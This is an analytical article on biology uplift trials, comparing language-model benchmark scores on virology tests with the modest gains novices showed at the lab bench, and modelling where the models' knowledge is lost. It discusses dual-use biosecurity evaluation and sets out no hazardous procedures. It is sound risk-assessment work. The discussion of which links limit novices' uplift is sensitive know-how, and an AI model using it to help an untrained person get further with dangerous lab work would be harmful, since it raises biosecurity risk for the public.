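# Why novices in biology uplift trials get less from language models than the models know

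## What the explanation claims and how it can be tested

Large language models now answer hard written questions about biology better than most trained biologists do. This has raised hopes for research, but also fears that the models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Both assume that people with access to a model can use its knowledge, but there is little laboratory evidence for this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

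One explanation is that the models had the knowledge but the beginners could not extract or use it, because they did not know what to ask, could not tell a good answer from a bad one, or could not put a good answer into practice. Hong and colleagues propose a version of this as one of several hypotheses. Testing it requires distinguishing between two kinds of study that measure different things.

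A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers give the questions directly to the model to get a model-alone score. They often also get an expert baseline by giving the same questions to specialists, who may look things up but may not use a language model.

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people access to a language model and compare their performance on a task with that of a similar control group, which works without one and usually has ordinary internet access. The control group is needed because search engines, textbooks and videos already teach a good deal of biology, and some people would succeed with those alone. The difference between the groups' results is what the model added. In most of these trials the participants are novices, people with little or no training in the task.

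So a model can score high on a benchmark and still give novices little or no uplift in a trial. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such a trial measures the combination of a model's capability and the participants' ability to use it. The result alone cannot show which of the two fell short.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

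The benchmark that comes up most often in this debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Experts wrote the questions in the field's technical vocabulary. SecureBio says there are 322 of them, some with images, about practical virology, especially working out why an experiment has failed. The test focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

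The format is stricter than ordinary multiple choice. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out every true one. Someone who misjudges a single statement gets no credit, even if they understand most of the problem. Someone guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

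This helps to explain why the expert baseline is only about 22%, even though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The figure is useful for comparing scores marked the same way, but it doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about virology four times out of five. Models compared very well with the experts from the start. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

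Newer models have scored higher. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, above every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, at about 54%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists 58% for that model, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. Differences of this size mean little, because the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reversed when Anthropic updated the way it runs the test. Under the older set-up, which Anthropic used for its Opus 5 card in July, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%.

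The best models score more than two and a half times the expert average, so the claim that they outperform specialists on written virology questions is well supported. But they still get about four questions in ten wrong, and a novice who trusts such a model completely will sometimes make mistakes as a result. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial dated from the summer of 2025 and scored lower than these.

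The VCT result is consistent with results from other biology tests. Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) gathered results from several of them, and Hong and colleagues cite it for the finding that leading models beat experts on protocol development, troubleshooting and general biological knowledge. They also chose the models for their trial based on such scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* plots much of the same data over time. In early 2023 the models scored below the expert baselines on most of the tests. They have since passed those baselines, and on many tests their scores are now too close to full marks to show which models are better.

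Novices do benefit from the models' knowledge on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with only the internet scored 5% on VCT, while novices with language models scored 28%, higher than the experts. On most of the study's benchmarks, however, the best model working alone did better than novices using models. The explanation has to account for how much of the models' help reaches users and where the rest is lost.

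### Four links from the model's knowledge to the novice's success

Suppose a novice faces a problem at the bench and turns to a language model. For the model's knowledge to solve the problem, four things have to happen in sequence, each with some probability.

- K, knowledge: the model can give the right answer when somebody puts the question well.
- A, asking: given that the model can, this user asks well enough to bring the answer out. The usual word for this is elicitation.
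- R, recognition: given that the right answer has appeared, the user sees that it is right and accepts it.
- D, doing: given that the user has accepted it, he or she carries it out correctly.

The probability of success by this route is the product:

success = K × A × R × D

In an invented example where K is 0.9, A is 0.6, R is 0.7 and D is 0.5, success = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.19. The model is right nine times out of ten, yet the novice succeeds less than one time in five. If the model were never wrong, success would rise only to 0.21. Keeping K at 0.9 and raising D to 0.75 would raise success to 0.28. If the explanation is correct, better benchmark scores will do little for novices until the human links improve too, or until better models start to do some of the asking and checking for them, which would raise A and R.

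The four links in the formula need not be independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on the user having got that far. A researcher must therefore measure R only among users who had the right answer in front of them, and D only among those who accepted it. Multiplying an R from one group of people by a D from another can give the wrong product, since people who ask good questions probably also notice bad answers.

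Asking a model a good question is much easier on a benchmark than in a laboratory. An expert has already written the VCT question, named the method and listed the possible causes, so a novice who copies it into the chat asks about as well as the researchers did. In the laboratory, a novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to write the question and decide which features are worth mentioning. This difficulty has persisted with newer models. When Anthropic had fellows with scientific training probe Mythos 5.1 for dangerous capabilities, the fellows reported that they had to use their own subject knowledge to frame queries that brought out useful information. The exercise had no controls, so their reports don't show how large the effect is.

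Users can fail at recognition by accepting a model's wrong answers (over-reliance) or by rejecting or ignoring its right ones (under-reliance). Under-reliance lowers R directly. Over-reliance often causes a failure earlier in the chain, when a user believes a wrong first answer and so never asks the follow-up question that would have produced the right one. That counts as a failure of asking, although poor judgement caused it. In the same Mythos 5.1 exercises, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while those who did not tended to carry the errors forward.

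Doing depends in part on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. Examples are keeping a cell culture free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. SecureBio lists tacit knowledge among the things VCT covers, and a written question can ask what an experienced virologist would conclude from a photograph, but it cannot test whether the person answering has steady hands. D is an awkward link for the explanation because a novice can fail there for two different reasons. A novice who accepts good advice and then skips a step has failed to use the model. But one who follows every step and spills the sample would have failed even with a professor giving the instructions, which fits a rival explanation, lack of hand skill.

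The chain leaves out at least two things that matter in practice, and both make the formula underestimate the total chance of success. The first is repeated attempts. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at each task, and with a 0.19 chance per attempt, five independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 19% and 65%. The second is success without the model's help. People with a language model still have the internet, and some will solve the problem from a video. Long projects have the opposite effect, since every task must succeed. A workflow of three tasks, each with a 0.19 chance and a single attempt, succeeds less than 1% of the time.

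### The realised share

Where a study has scores for the controls, for the assisted novices and for the model alone, one number summarises how much of the available gain the users obtained:

realised share = (assisted score − control score) / (model-alone score − control score)

Suppose controls score 10%, the model alone 50% and assisted novices 30% (invented figures again). The model could have added 40 points and the users gained 20, so the realised share is 0.5. This calculation doesn't use an expert baseline, so assisted novices can outscore experts and still get only half of the possible gain.

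If novices never succeed without the model, the control score is zero, the model-alone score is K, and the share equals A × R × D, the product of the human links with the model's knowledge divided out. In the invented example, that is 0.21. If controls succeed at some rate c, and assisted novices succeed at the same rate when the model doesn't help them, the share is A × R × D multiplied by K(1 − c)/(K − c). With K at 0.9 and c at 5%, this factor is 1.006, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. With c at 50%, it is 1.125, so the share overstates the users' performance by 12.5%.

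The share is also unstable when the model alone scores barely above the controls, because the denominator is then tiny and small changes in the data can move the share a lot. It also depends on which model supplies the model-alone score, since the best of several models scores higher than their average. A share above 1 means that the users contributed something the model lacked, perhaps by comparing the answers of two models. A share below 0 means that access to the model lowered the users' scores.

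The share usually can't be calculated for laboratory work, because there is no score for the model working alone. No language model did Hong and colleagues' tasks by itself, because people had to do the pipetting. Evidence about laboratory work has to come from other sources, mainly records of what novices asked, what the models answered and what happened next.

### What each link predicts

If novices ask badly or misjudge the answers, novices using a model should score lower on a written test than the model does alone. Doing hardly matters on such a test, since it only involves submitting an answer, so a shortfall points to A or R. If the novices can paste in a question worded by an expert, the shortfall points mostly to R. This is the cleanest prediction, but it doesn't directly cover bench work.

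If novices gain little because they ask poor questions and fail to recognize good answers, then skilled users should also gain more from the same model. The opposite is just as plausible, since a model that substitutes for expertise should most help people who have none. Comparing experts with novices can test which prediction is right, but the results need careful interpretation. Experts often do well without a model, which leaves them less room to improve. They also bring knowledge of the subject, which may matter more or less than practice with chatbots.

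Training in how to question a model should raise A and therefore the final result. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot test this, because all 153 participants took the same four-hour course in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. A proper test would assign the training at random. If the training then made no difference, either participants' questioning was not what limited the result or the course was poor, and it would be hard to tell which.

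Transcripts offer the most direct evidence. If recognition is weak, they should contain correct answers that the user passed over. If asking is weak, the right answer should be missing from the conversation, although the same model produces it once an expert rewords the question. If the expert's wording fails as well, the problem is K, and the benchmark has overstated what the model knows about this kind of work. If the right answer appeared and the novice followed it but the cells died anyway, better use of the model would not have saved them. Reading transcripts this way is slow, and the METR post mentions the unsolved problem of searching hundreds of pages of them for places where a model gave wrong advice.

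## Laboratory trials: what novices achieved and how they used the models

Few researchers have measured what untrained people achieve in a laboratory with a language model. The largest study by far is the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, hosted it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The team also logged what participants asked the models and looked up online.

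### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, half were in biological fields, and those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, where the norm is 100. People like this should learn to use a chatbot faster than most.

Everyone first took a four-hour course on writing prompts, using a model's image features and guarding against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The course didn't use examples from the trial's tasks. A random draw then gave 77 people access to models and put the other 76 in the control group.

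Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Both groups had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The team blocked email and messaging for both groups, and blocked language models for the controls, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and switch between them freely. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop them from answering dangerous questions about biology, so these filters can't explain the poor result. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much difference.

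The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into larger molecules (molecular cloning) and getting cells to produce a virus (virus production). In the last, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used low-risk materials and a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself.

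The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, work out which equipment they needed and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had to frame the problem themselves, which an expert does in advance for a benchmark. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

### What the two groups achieved

Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the control rate.

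More people completed the individual tasks, and the models look better on these. The table compares the results with the success rates the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Result with models | Result with internet only | Assumed with models | Assumed with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
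| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 85.5% | 58.5% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 63% | 42% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Participants with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). That P value comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. Still, the models probably did help with cell culture, because participants who had them also did better on other measures of it. They succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four for the controls. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the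 success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

The researchers had assumed that models would add 27 percentage points in cloning and only five in cell culture, but the models added nothing in cloning and about 14 points in cell culture. This is surprising because much of the difficulty in cloning is working out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use, while cell culture requires manual skill and practised observation. If models failed novices only in manual work, they should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

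Participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and more people with models got that far. Of those who did, about 26% with models and 21% without produced the virus, so part of the apparent advantage in virus production came from the earlier task.

The same counts show how much the main outcome depended on luck. Of the fourteen people with models who produced the virus, four had also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine controls who produced it. If two more of those fourteen had succeeded at cloning, the group with models would have done better than the controls on this outcome.

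Because the numbers were so small, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related and allows for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the observed 0.79 because it draws on the better results in the separate tasks.

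The 1.42 is sometimes misread. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes it as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but it refers to success at whole tasks. Hong and colleagues measured progress separately, by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps and counting how many people reached each one. A larger share of the participants with models reached 21 of the 22, the exception being the final step in cloning. (Active Site, in its own summary, counts 16 of 17, with the same exception.)

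Novices with models led at 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps are not independent tests. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so a few extra people who got a long way can produce a lead at every step. Part of the lead also came from more people with models starting the tasks. When the researchers analysed each task as a whole, the probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. This is reasonable evidence that the models helped novices start the tasks and make progress, but much weaker evidence that they helped them finish.

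### What the trial could have detected

The trial had enough participants to detect the difference its designers expected. With completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting it. But the control group's actual rate was 6.6%, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a completion rate of about 12%. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate and the trial would probably have missed the effect. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, equivalent to a rate of about 17%, was 73%.

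In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the controls and 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks. They clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without a model. The data also count strongly against the gain of 15 percentage points they predicted from having a model, since the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. It is less clear whether they overestimated the relative advantage, because the data don't exclude their prediction that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.25.

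Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial and wrote about its lessons for METR, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. That seems fair, since a small absolute gain matters for risk whatever the reason for it. Whether the models had useful knowledge that the participants missed is a separate question, and the records of what participants did are more helpful for answering it than the completion rates.

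### How the participants used the models

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a session. They made fewer internet searches than the controls and spent more time with the models than on any single website. But Hong and colleagues found that total use over the eight weeks varied widely, from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per person.

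A beginner who can't describe what is wrong with a dish of cells can still photograph it, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. This figure may be too high, because it covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's data had no file export, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all the tokens, so someone who sent photographs only to Claude would count as never having sent any.

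At the end of the trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a procedure may teach manual technique better than reading about it, which is plausible, especially for learning to avoid contaminating the cells. But participants with models could use three companies' products, and if they split their votes among them, YouTube could rank first even if most people found one model or another more helpful. The ranking is evidence that participants valued demonstrations, but not that they got little from the models.

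Between week 2 and week 8 of the trial, the participants who had models came to think the models helped them less, while the controls came to think models would have helped them more. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to shortcomings of the models in practice rather than to the difficulty of the work.

This inference is reasonable, but someone who gets a useless answer usually can't tell whether a better question would have produced a good one. The survey results would look much the same whether the models lacked the knowledge, the participants asked for it badly, or the participants started with unrealistic hopes.

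### Did the novices fail to draw out what the models knew?

Hong and colleagues think participants may have had trouble drawing out the models' full capabilities. They point out that use was uneven, that some people never uploaded an image, and that heavier users were not clearly more successful. They take this last result to suggest that using a model well may require more prompting skill than people gained from the course and from practice. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence for this.

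Part of the problem is statistical. The researchers tested the link between use and success only for cell culture, because too few people completed the other main tasks. Each additional standard deviation of token use (a common measure of how much people differ) was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success. From the group's overall success rate of 69%, that would be a rise to about 75%. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which corresponds to success rates from 61% to 86%, so heavy use could have been anything from mildly harmful to very helpful.

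For images, the odds ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52, or success rates from about 57% to 77%. This interval is too wide to show whether sending photographs helps. Righetti writes in his post for METR that finding out will probably take more data.

People who are stuck ask for more help, which can bias comparisons between heavy and light users of the model, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the participants find cell culture easy, send ten prompts a day and succeed 80% of the time. The other half find it hard, send 36 prompts a day and succeed 60% of the time, up from the 40% they would have achieved without the model. The heavy users do worse than the light users, although the model helped them a great deal. The bias can also go the other way, because determined people may ask more questions and work more carefully. To separate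 these effects, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people use the model or how they use it.

The token count is also a poor measure of help with cell culture, because it is an average over all of a participant's sessions, including those spent on other tasks. Long answers and pasted DNA sequences use many tokens, so a participant could have a high count because of cloning. Even a perfect count would measure how much participants asked, while the explanation is about how well they asked.

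If the explanation is right, more skilled users should gain more from a model. But in the same analysis, among participants with models, earlier experience was associated with lower estimated odds of success in cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.78 for experience with language models (interval 0.46 to 1.31) and 0.82 for experience in biology (0.50 to 1.36). These intervals are also wide, and the researchers had deliberately recruited people with little laboratory experience and given them all the same course, which leaves less variation to study. The results therefore neither support nor refute the explanation.

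Non-verbal reasoning was the only characteristic clearly associated with success, and the association was about as strong with models (odds ratio 1.84) as without them (1.95). It should have been weaker with models if they had replaced the participants' own reasoning, and stronger if only people who reasoned well could use them effectively.

#### What the transcripts add

Reading the conversation logs could settle much of this, but Hong and colleagues devote only a paragraph to them. They report that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for procedural work such as cell culture but had trouble with cloning, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. They don't say how many conversations they read or how they classified them, and they don't count the failures of each kind.

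For cell culture, this account goes against the idea that novices are generally unable to ask models for help. Participants asked, the models gave useful answers, and success rates rose. Nearly a third of participants still failed, perhaps because they lacked hand skill, but the paper doesn't report how many of them had good advice at the time.

Cloning is the more informative case, because the team recorded when participants requested materials. Those with models submitted their first requests sooner than the controls did, but they reached a correct request at about the same rate.

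Many participants seem to have accepted a wrong list of materials because they couldn't recognise that it was wrong. It is unknown how often the same model would have given an expert the correct list, because Hong and colleagues don't report having an expert put the participants' problems to the models again. The models often produced wrong sequences, which suggests that they were part of the problem. The paper's discussion also says that newer, specialised biology systems make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis. This supports the same conclusion, because a better model can supply missing knowledge but wouldn't by itself make users better at asking for it.

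The researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark, so the models could no doubt answer some questions about the subject correctly. But a good score on set questions doesn't guarantee a correct answer about two particular DNA molecules and a long inventory, and one wrong item can ruin the result in the laboratory.

The explanation is therefore possible, but the trial doesn't prove it. The best evidence for it is that participants were quick to request the wrong materials and confident enough to submit those requests. But that also fits the possibility that the models didn't know the answer.

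### Smaller laboratory studies

Three other groups have studied this question in the laboratory, all on a smaller scale or over a shorter time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein, a procedure that takes about three days.

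On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five controls. After the second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one on the first attempt, and in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small for firm conclusions and argue that such studies should focus on how a model's help succeeds or fails.

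In early tests, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. Even a complete beginner can recognise this mistake, but recognising it helps only if the user can then get a better answer. The volunteers still didn't know how to operate the machine, and the researchers report that such errors caused a lot of confusion. The o1 model seemed to avoid the problem, but its answers were often so long that searching through them slowed people down. For those users, the right answer might well have been on the screen, among text they didn't need.

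The study's result is hard to compare with the larger trial's because an expert offered help to participants who were stuck. For people with the model, this could include help writing another prompt. The expert was not supposed to give away the next step, but the help still supplied some of the skill that novices are thought to lack. The controls were offered help too, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say this may be one reason so many of them succeeded.

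Controls also did well in a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, which made uplift hard to detect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people took part, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet, and that the company saw no evidence of uplift. But the procedures were fairly basic and everyone did surprisingly well, so the model could have helped very little.

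Anthropic instead concluded from the pilot that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had assumed. The cell culture result in Hong and colleagues' trial suggests the same, since more than half of the controls taught themselves the technique from the internet in eight weeks. But the virus production results suggest that this optimism isn't warranted for harder work.

The most positive claims come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models could first write accurate protocols for experiments in late 2024, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts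 with only the internet. It also reports that AISI found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model.

The first of these two findings compares how well people write a plan with and without a model. Someone can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out, so a fivefold gain in planning is compatible with a small gain at the bench. The second finding, that novices can succeed with a model, is about bench work, but it doesn't by itself show how many would have succeeded without one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 69% of the novices with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the controls.

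AISI's results count against any strong claim that novices can't get useful biology out of a model, since they evidently can, at least for written protocols. Hong and colleagues group AISI's laboratory work with the Los Alamos and Anthropic pilots as studies that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both.

### The lack of trials with newer models

These results all come from models at least a year old, and no laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and notes that the size of the gain may depend on users' existing expertise.

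The delay has practical causes. Righetti writes for METR that the 2025 trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is between his estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). He thinks the main shortage is of skilled staff, and proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores are still informative about real use.

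He also warns that trials like this one may underestimate what people could do with the same models outside the study. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use them, and other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. If he is right about the slow learners, practice alone would bring out some of the missing benefit. There was no direct sign of this in the 2025 trial, whose participants practiced for eight weeks and considered the models less helpful at the end than they had in week 2.

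## Novices with a model compared with the model alone

With written questions, researchers can compare novices using a model to the model alone, which they couldn't do in the laboratory trials. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight sets of biology tasks, in a joint project of the data company Scale AI and SecureBio with researchers from Oxford and Berkeley.

### How the study worked

Ten people answered the written questions, and most of them had studied subjects such as English, communications, psychology or film. Another 47, with backgrounds in science or engineering, did the tasks that involved programming. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, says that some people in both groups already had experience evaluating models and writing prompts. Other biology novices without that experience might get less from the same models.

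Participants could take up to 90 minutes on each question in four of the sets, four to six hours on tasks in three others, and 13 hours on one long virology task. Every half hour they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last guess.

Participants with model access could use several leading models from 2025 and switch between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most messages, about a third of the total. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The models kept their usual safeguards, unlike those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

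### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that they got 4.16 times as many answers right. The odds of a right answer are the probability p of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

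After statistical adjustment, controls were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. Zhang and colleagues report an adjusted accuracy with models of just over 17%, which is consistent with this because the 5% is rounded. Accuracy with models was therefore about three and a half times that of controls. *From Protocol to Pipette* slightly overstates this as roughly four times. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

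This gain is large and much clearer than anything in the laboratory trials. The adjusted figures are lower than most of the raw scores, probably because the statistical method estimates the chance of success on a typical question, and many of the questions were very hard.

### The scores side by side

The table shows the mean scores that Zhang and colleagues state in their results, as fractions of full marks. A dash means they don't state the score there. The Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests use the same all-or-nothing marking as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

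| Task set | Tasks | Controls | Assisted novices | Experts | Average model alone | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | – | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 28 | – | 0.422 | – | – | 0.633 |
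| Humanity's Last Exam (hard short-answer questions) | 18 | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 | 0.211 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 1 | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – | – |
| Long virology task | 1 | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – | – |

Assisted novices did better than controls on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four that had an expert baseline. Their lead over the experts is less certain than their lead over the controls. Two novices with models answered each VCT question, so their score of 0.277 comes from about 120 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.36, which includes the experts' 0.222. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The safer conclusion is that novices with models did about as well as experts on the VCT.

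The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in working with disease-causing organisms, has all the figures needed for the realised share:

realised share = (0.413 − 0.104) / (0.411 − 0.104) = 0.309 / 0.307 = 1.01

On this test, novices with a model scored as well as the average model alone. This is strong evidence against the general claim that novices can't use what models know, but the estimate is imprecise. The assisted score comes from about 80 answers. Given sampling error in that score alone, the share of the gap between unassisted novices and the average model that the novices closed could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.36. The true uncertainty is greater, because the same ten people supplied the answers and people differ in ability.

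The 1.01 may also be too high. It is based on the average model, although the novices could use the best one. Zhang and colleagues also mention that models tested alone refused some prompts on more than one task set. If any refusals on this test counted as wrong answers, the 0.411 understates what the models knew.

Assisted novices also scored clearly below the best model alone on two other sets. They scored 0.253 against the model's 0.492 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, and 0.422 against 0.633 on LAB-Bench. Calculating the exact share requires a control score, but an upper limit can be found without one. When assisted novices score below the model, the share falls as the control score rises, so it is highest if controls scored zero. The share is therefore at most 0.253 / 0.492 = 0.51 for molecular biology and 0.422 / 0.633 = 0.67 for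 LAB-Bench. If controls scored 0.10 on the first and 0.25 on the second, the shares would be 0.39 and 0.45.

These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error in the novices' scores. Part of them may come from comparing novices with the best of several models, since the top score is partly due to luck and nobody knew in advance which model would get it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with a model had an accuracy of 0.278, higher than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on less structured questions. That may be true, but the difference could also be chance. Only one novice with a model answered each of the 18 questions, and they got five right. Someone with the best model's accuracy of 0.211 would get at least five right about a third of the time. A few participants also found questions from this exam posted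 in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, sets the novices' 28% on the VCT beside scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Those figures would put the realised share between 0.40 and 0.45. But the novices used models from 2025, before the latest ones existed. A fair comparison would use the scores of the models they had, which would probably give a higher share.

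#### The long virology task

The long virology task was the only set on which assisted novices did no better than controls. Assisted novices scored 0.534 and controls scored 0.582, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had 15 people per task. The researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper on the method and up to two hours to study it, and they think this meant participants had to read information rather than find it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other sets came from finding the relevant facts. That would fit the controls' complaints that they had to sift through papers they barely understood.

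The scores for people and models on this task aren't comparable. The models didn't receive the paper, although they had web access and consistently found the right literature. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers also accidentally left a required item out of the instructions for people, so they marked the last part on seven criteria for people and ten for models.

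The realised share is also meaningless here. Zhang and colleagues report that the average model scored below the assisted novices, who scored below the controls. The numerator and denominator are therefore both negative, which makes the share positive, as it would be if the models had helped.

### A simple model of copying

A realised share between 0 and 1 has a natural interpretation. Suppose a novice adopts the model's answer with probability d and otherwise submits an answer of his or her own:

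score = d × model + (1 − d) × own

Here "model" is the model's chance of being right, and "own" is the chance that the novice's own answer is right. If a model scores 0.50, the novice alone would score 0.10 and d is 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34. Solving for d gives

d = (score − own) / (model − own)

If the control score is a good estimate of "own", this is the realised share. A share of 0.6 would then mean that people adopted the model's answer 60% of the time.

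The formula assumes that people are equally likely to adopt a right answer and a wrong one. In other words, it assumes that they have no ability to recognise good answers, which is the very ability in question. A more realistic version has two probabilities, a for accepting a right answer and b for accepting a wrong one:

score = a × model + own × (1 − a × model − b × (1 − model))

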